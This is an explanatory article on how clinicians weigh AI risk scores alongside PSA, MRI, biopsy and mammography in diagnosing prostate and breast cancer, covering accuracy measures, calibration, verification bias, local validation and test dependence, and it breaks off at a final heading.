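# Using an AI risk score alongside tumour markers, imaging and biopsy in clinical diagnosis

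## What markers, scans, risk scores and biopsies each tell a clinician

An AI risk score is a trained model's estimate of the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease, based on the patient's images, laboratory values or records. Clinicians usually read it alongside tumour markers (substances in blood, urine or tissue whose levels help indicate how likely cancer is) and scans interpreted by a radiologist. They may also order a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. To weigh the score properly, clinicians need to know what each of these other tests measures and how it can be wrong.

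Suspected prostate cancer is a useful example because one man can have all of these tests within weeks. England's best-practice timetable allows 14 days from a family doctor's referral to the biopsy result, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), a planning document from the institute that advises the National Health Service (NHS). The disease is common, and most men who have it die of something else. The American Urological Association's *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2023), a guideline amended this year, estimates about 334,000 diagnoses and 36,000 deaths in the United States in 2026. Doctors therefore try to find the dangerous tumours without also finding many harmless ones.

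### One man's route from blood test to tissue

An invented patient, aged 64, has a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level of 6 ng/mL on a blood test ordered by his family doctor. PSA is a protein that both healthy and cancerous prostate cells release into the blood. A typical cut-off for men in their sixties is 4.5 ng/mL, so his level counts as raised. Rajih, Bakhsh and colleagues point out in *Utilization of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer detection* (2025) that benign enlargement or inflammation of the gland can also raise PSA. A urinary infection or a recent catheter can do the same. In 25% to 40% of people with a newly raised PSA, the level is normal at the next test, and the American Urological Association advises doctors to repeat the test before ordering a scan or biopsy. In a meta-analysis that the association cites, only about 22% of positive PSA screening tests pointed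 to an actual cancer. PSA can also be misleadingly low, because 5-alpha reductase inhibitors, which treat an enlarged prostate, reduce it in many of the men who take them.

The man's second test again shows a PSA of 6. His clinician now needs to know the size of his prostate, because a large benign gland releases more PSA than a small one. PSA density is the PSA level divided by the volume of the gland. If his prostate measures 50 cc, his density is 0.12. The same PSA from a 30 cc gland would give 0.20, which is more worrying. Researchers have proposed cut-offs from 0.07 to 0.15, and the association warns against basing a decision on any of them alone. Calculating the density requires no further test beyond the scan that supplies the volume, but an error in the volume makes the density wrong too. If the true volume were 40 cc instead of 50 cc, his density would be 0.15.

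The scan is usually magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The radiologist looks at the anatomy and at how freely water moves through the tissue, because densely packed tumour cells restrict that movement. Full multiparametric MRI also includes images taken with a contrast agent, which requires a cannula in the arm and a longer appointment. Some centres leave the contrast out. The radiologist then grades the suspicion of significant cancer from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale. The American Urological Association pooled 23 studies in which biopsies found significant cancer in 7% of cases graded 1 or 2, 11% of those graded 3, 37% of those graded 4 and 70% of those graded 5.

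Those percentages depend a good deal on who reads the scan. In PROBASE, a German screening trial, experienced reference radiologists who treated grades 4 and 5 as positive detected 79% of the significant cancers among 114 men. Local radiologists detected 55% using the same images and rule.

Suppose the radiologist gives our patient a PI-RADS score of 3. Software can analyse the same images and produce an AI risk score. Lucida Medical sells one such product, Prostate Intelligence (Pi). *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency* (Sushentsev, Arya et al., 2026) describes how Pi rates each lesion and each patient on a continuous scale from 1 to 5. The scale looks like PI-RADS, and its scores are not percentages. To convert a 3.6 into a probability, clinicians need calibration data showing how often men with that score turn out to have cancer.

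The score requires no extra needle or scanner time, but it can harm the patient later by leading to an unnecessary biopsy or false reassurance. It also depends on the quality of the images. NICE lists several things that can impair these products or rule out their use, including metal hip implants, earlier prostate treatment and, for some products, a biopsy in the preceding weeks.

If suspicion remains, a urologist or specialist nurse takes samples from the prostate with needles passed through the rectum or the skin in front of it. In a targeted biopsy, they take at least two cores from each suspicious area on the MRI. In a systematic biopsy, they take 12 or more from across the whole gland. Doing both finds more cancers, including harmless ones. When Hugosson and colleagues left out the systematic cores in a randomised trial, detection of the lowest-grade cancers fell from 1.2% to 0.6% and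 detection of significant cancers from 1.1% to 0.8%, though the trial was too small to show whether the drop in significant cancers was real. Biopsy causes pain and bleeding and carries a risk of infection, which was about 2% by either route in the trials that the American Urological Association reviewed. The needle can also miss a tumour or sample only its less aggressive part.

The pathologist assigns any cancer a grade group from 1 to 5, according to how far the tissue has lost its normal glandular pattern. Men with grade group 1 very rarely die of the disease, so "significant prostate cancer" usually means grade group 2 or higher. This distinction affects how one counts success, because in one multicentre study 44% of cancers found on a first biopsy were grade group 1, and for many of those men the diagnosis itself may have been the main harm.

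PSA, PSA density, the PI-RADS grade and the AI risk score are indirect evidence that raises or lowers the estimated probability of cancer. A biopsy examines the tissue itself, so researchers commonly use it as the reference standard, meaning the result they treat as true when they train or evaluate another test. Indirect evidence can occasionally be enough without a biopsy. When PSA is above 50 ng/mL and there is no infection or other benign cause, the probability of high-grade cancer is as high as 98.5% by one estimate. In such cases, the association accepts that doctors may skip the biopsy if it would be risky or if treatment cannot wait.

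### What the accuracy figures mean

Published studies describe all these tests in the same few terms, which are easiest to learn by counting patients. The example below applies a test for significant prostate cancer to two groups of 1,000 men, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The test is positive in 90% of men who have such cancer and negative in 80% of men who do not.

| | 30% have significant cancer | 5% have significant cancer |
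|---|---|---|
| Cancer, test positive | 270 | 45 |
| Cancer, test negative | 30 | 5 |
| No cancer, test positive | 140 | 190 |
| No cancer, test negative | 560 | 760 |
| Share of positives with cancer | 270 of 410 (66%) | 45 of 235 (19%) |
| Share of negatives with cancer | 30 of 590 (5%) | 5 of 765 (under 1%) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 270 of 300, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 560 of 700, or 80%. Both start from the patient's true state, but the clinician knows only the result and wants the probability of disease given that result. For a positive result, this probability is the positive predictive value, which is 66% in the left-hand column.

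In the right-hand column, the same test has a positive predictive value of 19%. There are fewer true positives because only 50 men have cancer instead of 300, and more false positives because 950 men don't have it instead of 700. The test produces about four false alarms for every cancer found in this second group, compared with about one for every two cancers found in the first. A negative result is more reassuring in the second group, though mostly because those men were unlikely to have cancer anyway.

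The probability of disease before the test is the pre-test probability. To update it for one patient, it helps to work in odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not. A probability of 30% is odds of 300 to 700, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive result here it is 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5; for a negative result it is 10% divided by 80%, or 0.125. The rule is then one multiplication:

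odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

For a man with a starting probability of 30%, a positive result multiplies his odds of 0.43 by 4.5, giving 1.93. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a probability of 66%, as in the table. For a man starting at 5%, the same result raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.24 and the probability to 19%.

Both columns are close to real practice. Of the British men on whom Sushentsev and colleagues tested their model, 31% had significant cancer. *Artificial intelligence-derived transition zone PSA density as a triage tool* gives a figure of 6% to 13% for men with a negative MRI.

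MRI, when reduced to a yes or a no, is much better at lowering suspicion than at raising it. A Cochrane review put its sensitivity for significant cancer at 0.91 and its specificity at only 0.37, which gives likelihood ratios of about 1.4 for a suspicious scan and 0.24 for a clean one. By the same arithmetic as before, a man with a 30% chance of significant cancer goes to 38% after a suspicious scan and to 9% after a clean one. Treating the result as a yes or a no also loses information. Our man's PI-RADS 3 counts as a positive scan in most studies, yet in the pooled figures only 11% of such cases had significant cancer, well below the 30% he may have started from.

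PSA, PSA density and most AI risk scores are continuous, so someone has to choose the cut-off for a positive result. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs, and equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The Stockholm3 test, which combines several blood proteins with genetic variants and clinical facts, had an AUC of 0.74 for significant cancer, compared with 0.56 for PSA alone.

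A high AUC does not guarantee good decisions at the cut-off a hospital uses. In SCARLET-1, which Hall reported in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (2026), an MRI model had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.89 in three outside groups of patients. Researchers applied a cut-off with high specificity to the two screening groups. In the group with the highest AUC, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists had but more than doubled the unnecessary biopsies. In the other, it cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19% and found a similar number of significant cancers. Differences between the radiologists at each site may explain part of this contrast, because the model was compared with their readings.

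The table also simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed, when both can vary with the type of patient. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) covers a study of 600 patients in which another MRI product had an AUC of 0.813 overall but a significantly lower one in men on active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it.

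### Where a score can enter

A model can produce a risk score at several stages of diagnosis. The stage matters because the pre-test probability and the clinician's decision are different at each one.

A risk score can be used as early as before any imaging, when blood results and personal history can help a doctor choose whom to send for a scan. Doctors can use Stockholm3 this way, or online calculators that estimate a percentage risk from age, PSA, family history and earlier biopsies. Most men at this stage do not have significant cancer, so the right-hand column of the table is the better guide. The American Urological Association cautions that several calculators are based on data from before MRI became widespread.

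Software can help decide which scans radiologists read first. NHS radiologists usually read prostate scans in the order they arrive, and NICE sees a possible benefit in reading the most suspicious ones first. Software could also go further and diagnose some scans alone. *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the system diagnosed 195 of 400 examinations without a radiologist, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 94.7% each. The system selected those 195 examinations itself, so the figures do not apply to the other 205.

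More commonly, the software supports radiologists while they read the scan. It outlines the prostate, marks suspicious areas, assigns a risk category and drafts a report, and the radiologist makes the final decision. The NHS is now trying out this use. NHS England is funding a pilot of Pi at up to 15 hospitals (Digital Health, *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster*, 2025). In October 2026, NICE backed temporary use of five products while hospitals gather more evidence (pharmaphorum, *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, 2026). Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned that good performance at spotting abnormalities is different from evidence that patients do better, and that the evidence is still limited (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*).

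After the scan is read and before any biopsy, a model can combine the clinicians' existing results into one risk score. Sushentsev and colleagues trained theirs on 770 men, using the PI-RADS grade, the Pi score and a PSA density based on Pi's measurement of prostate volume. They tested it on 252 others, 137 of whom had gone on to biopsy. Following the model would have avoided 28 of those biopsies and missed one significant cancer, or avoided 46 and missed four with a stricter cut-off. The study was retrospective, and some of the team work for Lucida Medical. They also counted men with a negative MRI and no biopsy as free of significant cancer, so any cancer the model missed in that group would not have been counted. The PI-RADS grade is the most important input, so the score partly reflects the radiologist's own opinion.

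The last place for an AI score is the pathology laboratory, where software examines images of the biopsy slides, points out small areas of cancer and proposes a grade. Pathologists often disagree over whether a cancer belongs in grade group 2 or 3, and Rajih and colleagues cite studies in which software graded about as well as experts. NICE is also assessing such products, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). A score at this stage can correct a misreading of the slides, but it cannot reveal a tumour that the needle missed, because it describes only the sampled tissue.

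## Checking that a score is valid for this patient and this hospital

Suppose software at the 64-year-old's hospital gives him a 40% probability of significant prostate cancer. His urologist needs to know exactly what that number predicts, and whether it holds for men like him at this hospital, before acting on it. The hospital can settle most of this once for each product, largely from the regulator's summary and the manufacturer's instructions. It makes sense to check the predicted outcome first, then the inputs, the patients who supplied the data, the reference standard, the local calibration and the software version, because an early mismatch can make the later checks pointless.

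### What the score predicts, and by when

The same mammogram can produce one score for current cancer and another for future cancer. Zhang, Elabeid and colleagues (2026), in *From pixels to pathology*, studied a US network of breast centres that had both scores from the same vendor. The "case score" runs from 0 to 100 and expresses the software's confidence that a cancer is present. The "risk score" is the percentage risk of a breast cancer diagnosis in the short term. Among women diagnosed with cancer in 2021, the previous year's mammogram had a median case score of 52 and a median risk score of 0.57. The vendor classes a risk score above 0.60 as high. A clinician who read 0.57 as 57% would overstate the risk by a factor of 100, and one who read 52 as a 52% probability of cancer would be treating a confidence scale as a calibrated percentage.

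The two scores also lead to different actions. A high score for present cancer is a reason for more imaging or a biopsy now. A high score for future cancer gives the doctor nothing to biopsy, so the options are closer screening or medicines that lower risk. Lunca, Morarasu and Dimofte (2026), in *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening*, make the same distinction for bowel cancer, between background susceptibility and signals of an existing tumour or its precursor.

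Clairity Breast, a US test, uses a mammogram alone to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer in the next five years. The FDA (2025), the US medical device regulator, authorised it on 30 May 2025 under the name Allix5. The order covers women with no known breast cancer and states that the software is not intended to diagnose or detect the disease. Doctors are meant to consider the score only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram.

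The test's cut-offs come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres that writes guidelines. A five-year risk below 1.7% counts as average, 1.7% to 3% as intermediate and anything above 3% as high. *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports the results of applying the model to about 245,000 past mammograms. Five-year cancer incidence was 5.9% in the high group and 1.3% in the average group. The score did separate the groups, but about 94 of every 100 women in the high group were not diagnosed within five years.

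Women can now buy the test themselves. WFSU's *AI tools for predicting breast cancer risk are heading straight to consumers* (2026) covered the direct marketing in October. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who writes that the digital health company Everlywell charges $249 and requires no doctor's order. This appears to conflict with the FDA's order, which makes the software a prescription device, unless a clinician working with the seller authorises it. Buyers then take the report to their own doctors, who have to explain a score they did not request.

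Debra Monticciolo of the American College of Radiology, whom Schwitzer also quotes, fears that women with a low score will think they can stop worrying. Validation data in the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, support her concern. Excluding women who already had cancer at the time of the mammogram, the 40% of examinations with the lowest scores still accounted for about 18% of the cancers over the next five years. H. Gilbert Welch, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, has the opposite concern, that high scores will lead to extra scans and biopsies with no evidence that they save lives. Lin adds that nobody knows whether more accurate prediction improves outcomes for patients. A bowel cancer trial called TARGET-C, which Lunca and colleagues review, also gives reason for caution. Sending high-risk people for colonoscopy and giving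 everyone else a stool test found advanced tumours or precursors in 2.35% of participants, compared with 2.17% when everyone was offered the stool test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What goes into the score, and whose data built it

Clairity Breast uses only four standard X-ray views. It does not receive the woman's age, family history or genetic results, so a doctor who knows that her mother and sister had breast cancer may know something the score does not reflect. The risk score that Zhang and colleagues studied already accounts for age and breast density, so a doctor who raised it because the patient is 70 would be counting her age twice. A doctor could make the same mistake with the prostate cancer decision-support model of Sushentsev and colleagues, which already includes the PI-RADS grade and PSA density.

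The images must also come from equipment that the tool is authorised for. The FDA authorised Clairity Breast for two mammography systems, both made by Hologic, and only for 2D images that the machine acquires directly. The authorisation excludes synthetic 2D images, which some clinics use software to construct from 3D mammograms. In November 2026 the agency cleared a competitor, Mammo Risk, reportedly the first such image-based tool cleared for use with 3D mammography (Hall, 2026, *Mammography News*). RadNet's announcement, *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for Mammo Risk*, describes predictions over three, four and five years. A clinic comparing results from the two products would therefore need to check what period each percentage covers.

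Even for a product with this much documentation, it is hard to establish who was in the training data. The FDA's summary gives 365,916 examinations from 22 clinical sites. The RSNA press release gives 421,499 mammograms from 27 facilities in Europe, South America and the United States. The company, as Schwitzer reports it, refers to millions of images. These figures may be compatible, since each examination has at least four images and the RSNA's larger count may include data that the developers used for tuning or for a later version. A hospital should ask the vendor which figure applies to the version it is buying.

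In the FDA's summary, 62% of the training examinations came from White women, about 6% from Black women and under 3% from Asian women. Race was unknown for 30%. The validation study was a better test for Black women, who contributed 37% of its 77,511 examinations, all from five sites that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.73 for White women and 0.67 for Black women, so the model ranks Black women's risks less accurately. The AUC for Black women was still above the study's pass mark of 0.64, which reflects the performance of older risk calculators. There were too few examinations of women with breast implants to show that the test works for them, and the label carries a warning.

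A patient can also fall outside the validated group for reasons that demographic tables don't show, such as earlier prostate treatment or a known cancer under surveillance.

### What counted as the truth

Developers label each past patient as having cancer or not, and the model learns from those labels. Cancers are fairly easy to label because a pathologist has confirmed them. The "no cancer" labels are less reliable, because doctors rarely biopsy a patient whose results look unsuspicious, and any cancer the tests missed goes into the records as "no cancer". Statisticians call this partial verification.

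The effect can be large. Take the 1,000 men from the earlier table, 300 of whom have significant cancer, and a score with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The score is high in 410 men and low in 590. Suppose doctors biopsy all the men with high scores and a random one in ten of those with low scores. The biopsies find three of the 30 men with low scores who have cancer.

| | True value | Men without a biopsy counted as cancer-free | Men without a biopsy left out |
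|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Specificity | 80% | 81% | 29% |
| Cancer among men with low scores | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |

Counting the other men as cancer-free makes the score look almost perfect, because 27 of its 30 missed cancers are no longer counted. Leaving these men out has the same effect on sensitivity but sharply lowers specificity, because it removes most of the men whom the score correctly cleared. The last row is the useful one because the doctors chose the one in ten at random, so those 59 biopsies give the right cancer rate for all 590 men. Counting each of the 59 as ten men recovers the 30 missed cancers and therefore the true sensitivity.

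Real studies seldom have a random sample like that. In most retrospective studies, a radiologist's opinion decided who had a biopsy, which can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. If the software flags a tumour that the radiologist overlooked, and nobody takes a biopsy, the researchers will record a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues included only women who had a biopsy after suspicious imaging, 33.7% of whom had cancer. In that group, the previous year's risk score had an AUC of just 0.62. This is a fair measure of how well the score separates cancers from benign lesions that looked worrying enough to biopsy, but a poor guide to its performance in ordinary screening, where most women have nothing suspicious.

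The Clairity validation study was more careful than most in deciding which women were cancer-free. It required a clear mammogram or biopsy at least five years after the original examination. When that evidence was missing, the analysts treated the woman's status as uncertain and gave her a probability between 0 and 1. For training, though, the developers accepted the absence of a biopsy-proven cancer as evidence that a woman was cancer-free.

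Once a hospital uses a score to help decide who has a biopsy, the score affects which patients are later labelled as having cancer. Suppose the 30 men whom the score missed tend to have tumours that look alike on MRI. Their scores are low, so few have a biopsy, and 27 of the 30 are recorded as healthy. In those records, this appearance is nearly always harmless, so if the vendor retrains the model on them, it will give similar men even lower scores. Recalibrating on the same records would do similar damage, because the recorded cancer rate among low-scored men is 0.5%, while the true rate is 5%. This effect is inferred from how hospitals make labels, and it would be difficult to observe directly because the evidence consists of cancers that nobody found. Hospitals can limit the error by recording men without a biopsy as unverified and following them for long enough that missed cancers are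 found.

### Whether the percentages hold locally

A score is well calibrated if the predicted percentages match what happens. For example, about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% should turn out to have the disease. The AUC measures only how well the score ranks patients, not its calibration, so doubling every score would make the percentages wrong without changing the AUC.

The usual check is to sort patients by score, divide them into groups and compare the average prediction in each group with the observed rate. Analysts checked Clairity's test this way using ten equal groups, once with all the women and once without those who had a "current cancer", meaning one confirmed within 90 days of a suspicious mammogram.

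| Group by score | All women: predicted / observed | Without current cancers: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.91% / 0.67% | 0.91% / 0.64% |
| Fourth | 1.68% / 1.85% | 1.68% / 1.80% |
| Seventh | 2.91% / 3.20% | 2.89% / 2.74% |
| Ninth | 4.48% / 4.94% | 4.45% / 4.24% |
| Highest tenth | 9.05% / 9.19% | 8.65% / 5.73% |

Doctors are supposed to use the score after the radiologist has read the mammogram and picked out most of the visible cancers. Although the middle column looks excellent, the right-hand column is therefore closer to the situation of a woman with a clear mammogram and a high score. In her group, the model predicted 8.65% and the observed rate was 5.73%. Only 439 of the 77,511 examinations involved a current cancer, but leaving them out also lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.66. Some of the test's apparent ability to predict future cancers therefore came from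 detecting cancers that were already there.

The FDA accepted this overestimate because 5.73% is still far above the 1.7% or 3% at which guidelines recommend doing more. The label includes a caution about scores above 5%, particularly those above 10%. The FDA's reasoning works for deciding whether to offer an extra scan, but it is weaker for a woman deciding whether to take a risk-reducing drug with side effects, because she might well accept the drug at 9% and decline it at 6%.

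Average calibration is good near the cut-offs, but using them raises other difficulties. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* reports that the NCCN has now made a five-year risk of 1.7% or more, informed by AI analysis of a mammogram, a criterion for increased risk. Judging from the group averages, roughly 60% to 70% of the validation examinations scored above 1.7%, so the criterion would include most of the women screened. Individual scores also vary between images. When the developers altered images to imitate repeat mammograms, a woman's scores typically varied by 17.5% of their average, so a score of 1.7% could easily have been 1.4% or 2.0%.

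Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in subgroups. Clairity's analysts set a tolerance in advance for the gap between predicted and observed risk, then tested whether the model stayed within it. When they excluded current cancers, they could show that it did for White women, but not for Black, Asian or Hispanic women or for any of the three age groups. This does not prove that the percentages are wrong for those women. The summary lists small numbers, running many tests and worse performance by the software as possible reasons. The result for women under 50 matters most in practice, because the NCCN update extends the search for women at increased risk down to age 35.

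### Adjusting for a different prevalence

A model absorbs the prevalence of disease in the patients who trained it. Suppose the 64-year-old's 40% came from a model whose developers trained it in a specialist clinic where 34% of men had significant cancer. At his own hospital only 10% of the men assessed have it. The correction uses odds, as before:

adjusted odds = odds of the score × (local prevalence odds ÷ training prevalence odds)

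A score of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.667, the training prevalence of 34% to odds of 0.515, and the local prevalence of 10% to odds of 0.111. Multiplying 0.667 by 0.111 and dividing by 0.515 gives odds of 0.144, or a probability of about 13%. In the specialist clinic, 40% was only slightly above the average man's risk, so this patient's results had raised his odds by a factor of about 1.3. Multiplying the local odds by the same factor gives a risk of about 13%.

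The calculation assumes that the two places differ only in prevalence. Men with cancer must have the same spread of results in both, and so must men without it, which is often not the case. A hospital may have a low prevalence because local family doctors refer men early, in which case the cancers are probably also smaller and harder to see. Or the 10% may describe men with a negative MRI. If the score already uses the MRI, the negative result has already lowered it, and the adjustment would count the scan twice. In Zhang's study, the third of the women who had cancer might resemble cancer patients elsewhere, but the other two-thirds all had lesions suspicious enough to biopsy and do not resemble healthy women at a screening clinic. Correcting for prevalence alone would not make a score from one group valid for the other.

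So the adjusted 13% is a stopgap until the hospital has its own results. It can then group its patients by score and compare predictions with outcomes, as Clairity's analysts did. If every group is off by a similar factor, multiplying all the odds by one constant will correct the error. If high scores are too high and low scores too low, the scale also needs compressing. Clairity's error is almost entirely in the highest-scoring tenth of patients, so it fits neither pattern, and a constant that corrected it would make predictions for the other nine tenths less accurate.

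Checking a score locally takes more patients than people tend to expect. Among 200 men with an adjusted risk of 13%, the expected number of cancers is 26, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 17 to 35. A small hospital may have to pool its data with that of other hospitals that use the same software and similar scanners.

### A local threshold in practice

A hospital that wants a score only to decide which patients go first can avoid some of these difficulties by ranking the scores. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, did this at a safety-net hospital, one that mainly treats patients with public insurance or none. They used the one-year prediction from Mirai, a free, open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk from a mammogram. Over so short a period, predicting a cancer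 overlaps considerably with detecting one. Mirai's raw output has to be converted before it can be read as a percentage. The team ran the model on 114,229 of the hospital's own screening mammograms from 2006 to 2023 and set the threshold at the score that marked off the top 10%, a share the clinic's staff could handle.

The team then used the threshold on 4,145 women between December 2024 and June 2025. It flagged 525, or 12.7%, reasonably close to the plan. On one or two days a week, staff offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if the radiologist saw something, further imaging the same day. A hundred women accepted, and 94 got the immediate reading. Among women with a cancer found at screening, the median wait from mammogram to biopsy was 5.6 days with the fast service and 73.6 days for flagged women on ordinary days. A gap of more than two months is unlikely to be due to chance,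 although the medians come from only six and ten women and the team picked the days by staff availability, not at random.

The results on cancer detection are more mixed. The flagged group contained 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found. The other eight were in women Mirai had not flagged, and radiologists caught them in the normal way, which is a good argument for using a score like this to speed up care for some women but never to skip a reading. The team had expected about 60 cancers per 1,000 flagged women, based on historical mammograms. The rate was 60 per 1,000 among the 100 who accepted the fast service, but about 32 per 1,000 across all 525 flagged women. Short follow-up may explain part of the shortfall, because the team guaranteed only three months of it and did not count cancers found later. It also leaves the true number of cancers among unflagged women unknown. The threshold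 carried over well for controlling the workload, but less clearly for predicting how many cancers the flagged group would contain.

### After adoption

A check at the time of purchase goes out of date as patients, scanners and software change. The quickest warning sign is the share of patients above the threshold, because counting them requires no biopsy results. Chung and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Friedewald and colleagues used past mammograms to choose a threshold that would flag 14% of women. In live use it flagged 29%. A clinic staffed for 14% would have had twice the planned work from the start. A jump like this might be due to sicker patients, a different scanner setting or a threshold chosen on unrepresentative images, so the hospital needs to investigate to find the cause.

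New software versions can alter results just as abruptly. When the makers of MammoScreen, a program that looks for cancer on mammograms, compared version 4 with version 2, the AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.919, according to the regulatory summary that Innolitics reproduces. Even a better model ranks patients differently, and a cut-off that suited the old version may flag a different share of patients under the new one. A sensible precaution is to run both versions on the same stored local images before switching, and to save the version number with every score so that staff can later tell a change in the patients from a change in the program.

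Scanner upgrades should be treated the same way. The FDA also requires Clairity to monitor the test's performance in real use, look for the sources of any change and tell users how the test is currently performing. The company's plan covers hardware and software changes to compatible mammography machines, and statistics from individual sites that might indicate drift. A hospital should ask to see the company's performance reports and also keep its own figures, because a problem at one site may not show up in a national average.

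Calibration takes longer to monitor because it depends on outcomes. For a prostate score, biopsy results arrive within weeks, so the hospital can compare predicted and observed rates every few months. It should do this separately by age, ethnic group and scanner, though smaller groups will need a year or more of data before a gap means much. A five-year breast cancer score cannot be fully checked until five years after adoption, by which time the software will probably have changed. Shorter-term results can reveal a large error in the meantime. Audits of how often clinicians override the score can also help, though they test the clinicians as much as the software.

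Patients with low scores are the easiest to forget because their scores prompt no further action. If the 64-year-old's adjusted risk had been 3% and he had gone home without a biopsy, the hospital would learn of a missed cancer only if he came back or someone followed him up. Repeat PSA tests would find some missed cancers, and matching the hospital's list against a cancer registry would find others that were diagnosed elsewhere. Some hospitals may also be able to offer further tests to a small random sample of consenting men with low scores. This costs money and exposes a few men to procedures they probably don't need, but as the 59 biopsies in the example showed, even a modest random sample can reveal how many cancers the score is missing.

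## Combining the score with tumour markers and imaging

Even when a score passes these checks, the clinician still has to combine it with the scan and the blood tests. The arithmetic is the odds calculation from the earlier examples, known as Bayes' rule in odds form. With several tests, the odds after one become the odds before the next, as *Clinical Predictive Modeling of Heart Failure* sets out for a series of diagnostic steps. For a man who has an MRI and then an AI risk score, this gives:

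odds of cancer = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the MRI result × likelihood ratio of the score, given the MRI result

When an AI risk score is combined with an MRI result, the score's likelihood ratio should be calculated only from men with the same MRI result, a restriction people tend to forget. The ratio is the share of those with cancer who have a given score, divided by the share of those without cancer who have it. A vendor's validation study usually gives a different figure, calculated from all men whatever their MRI showed.

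Suppose a man starts with a 30% chance of significant cancer, or odds of 0.43. His MRI is suspicious, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 1.29 and the probability to 56%. The software then gives him a high score. Among men with a suspicious MRI, high scores are 1.5 times as common in those with cancer as in those without, so his odds rise to 1.93 and his probability to 66%. Across all men, high scores are four times as common in those with cancer, but using that ratio here would wrongly give odds of 5.14, or 84%.

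### Why a score from the same scan is not independent evidence

A ratio of 4 can shrink to 1.5, as it does in an invented group of 1,000 men, 300 of whom have significant cancer. The radiologist finds the MRI suspicious in 270 men with cancer and 210 without. The software gives a high score to 252 men with cancer and 147 without. The last column of the table gives the probability a clinician would get by multiplying the two stand-alone ratios.

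| MRI and score | Men with cancer | Men without cancer | True probability | Multiplied as if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, high | 243 | 126 | 66% | 84% |
| Suspicious, low | 27 | 84 | 24% | 21% |
| Clear, high | 9 | 21 | 30% | 20% |
| Clear, low | 21 | 469 | 4% | 1% |

In this group, 126 men without cancer have both a suspicious MRI and a high score. If the radiologist's and the software's errors were unrelated, about 44 would. The radiologist and the software worked from the same images, so a blurred scan or a patch of inflammation that resembles a tumour can mislead both. Statisticians call this conditional dependence, meaning that two tests tend to agree even among patients with the same true disease status.

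The bottom row may be more dangerous in practice. Multiplying the ratios makes a man with two reassuring results look about three and a half times safer than he is, because the software often misses the tumours that the radiologist overlooks. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the general pattern, in which the second test is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Here the score's sensitivity is 84% overall, 90% after a suspicious MRI and 30% after a clear one.

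It would also be wrong to reduce the likelihood ratio by the same proportion for every score. A high score after a clear MRI is rare in healthy men, so in this example it multiplies the odds of cancer by 7, compared with 4 when the score is used alone. The ratio has to match the patient's MRI result.

Tests on different material can also overlap. Rajih and colleagues point out that a radiologist reads a prostate MRI already knowing the man's PSA, age and biopsy history. If a high PSA leads the radiologist to assign grade 4 instead of grade 3, a clinician who then raises the probability again for the PSA has counted part of it twice. Running a second AI product on the same MRI has a similar problem. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak test eventually gives a confident diagnosis, but only if the repeats are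 independent given the patient's true state. Two programs that analyse the same scan are unlikely to meet that condition.

Dependence between tests can have a large effect in real data. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* covers patients who had five tests for a bacterial infection. A model that assumed independence predicted that 49 of them would be positive on all five, but 69 were. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* reviewed 22 British health technology assessments. Sixteen considered combinations of tests, and most of those either did not discuss dependence or assumed that there was none. Radiologists have also ignored dependence in experiments.

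Measuring the overlap requires patients who had both tests and whose true status is known. For people without the disease, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures it as the share who are negative on both tests minus the product of the two specificities. In the invented group, 67% of the men without cancer had a clear MRI and a low score. The product of the specificities, 70% and 79%, is 55%, so both tests are negative in 12 more of every 100 men without cancer than expected by chance. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* extends the idea to more than two tests by letting each test's accuracy depend on all the results before it.

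### Judgement, fixed rules and fitted models

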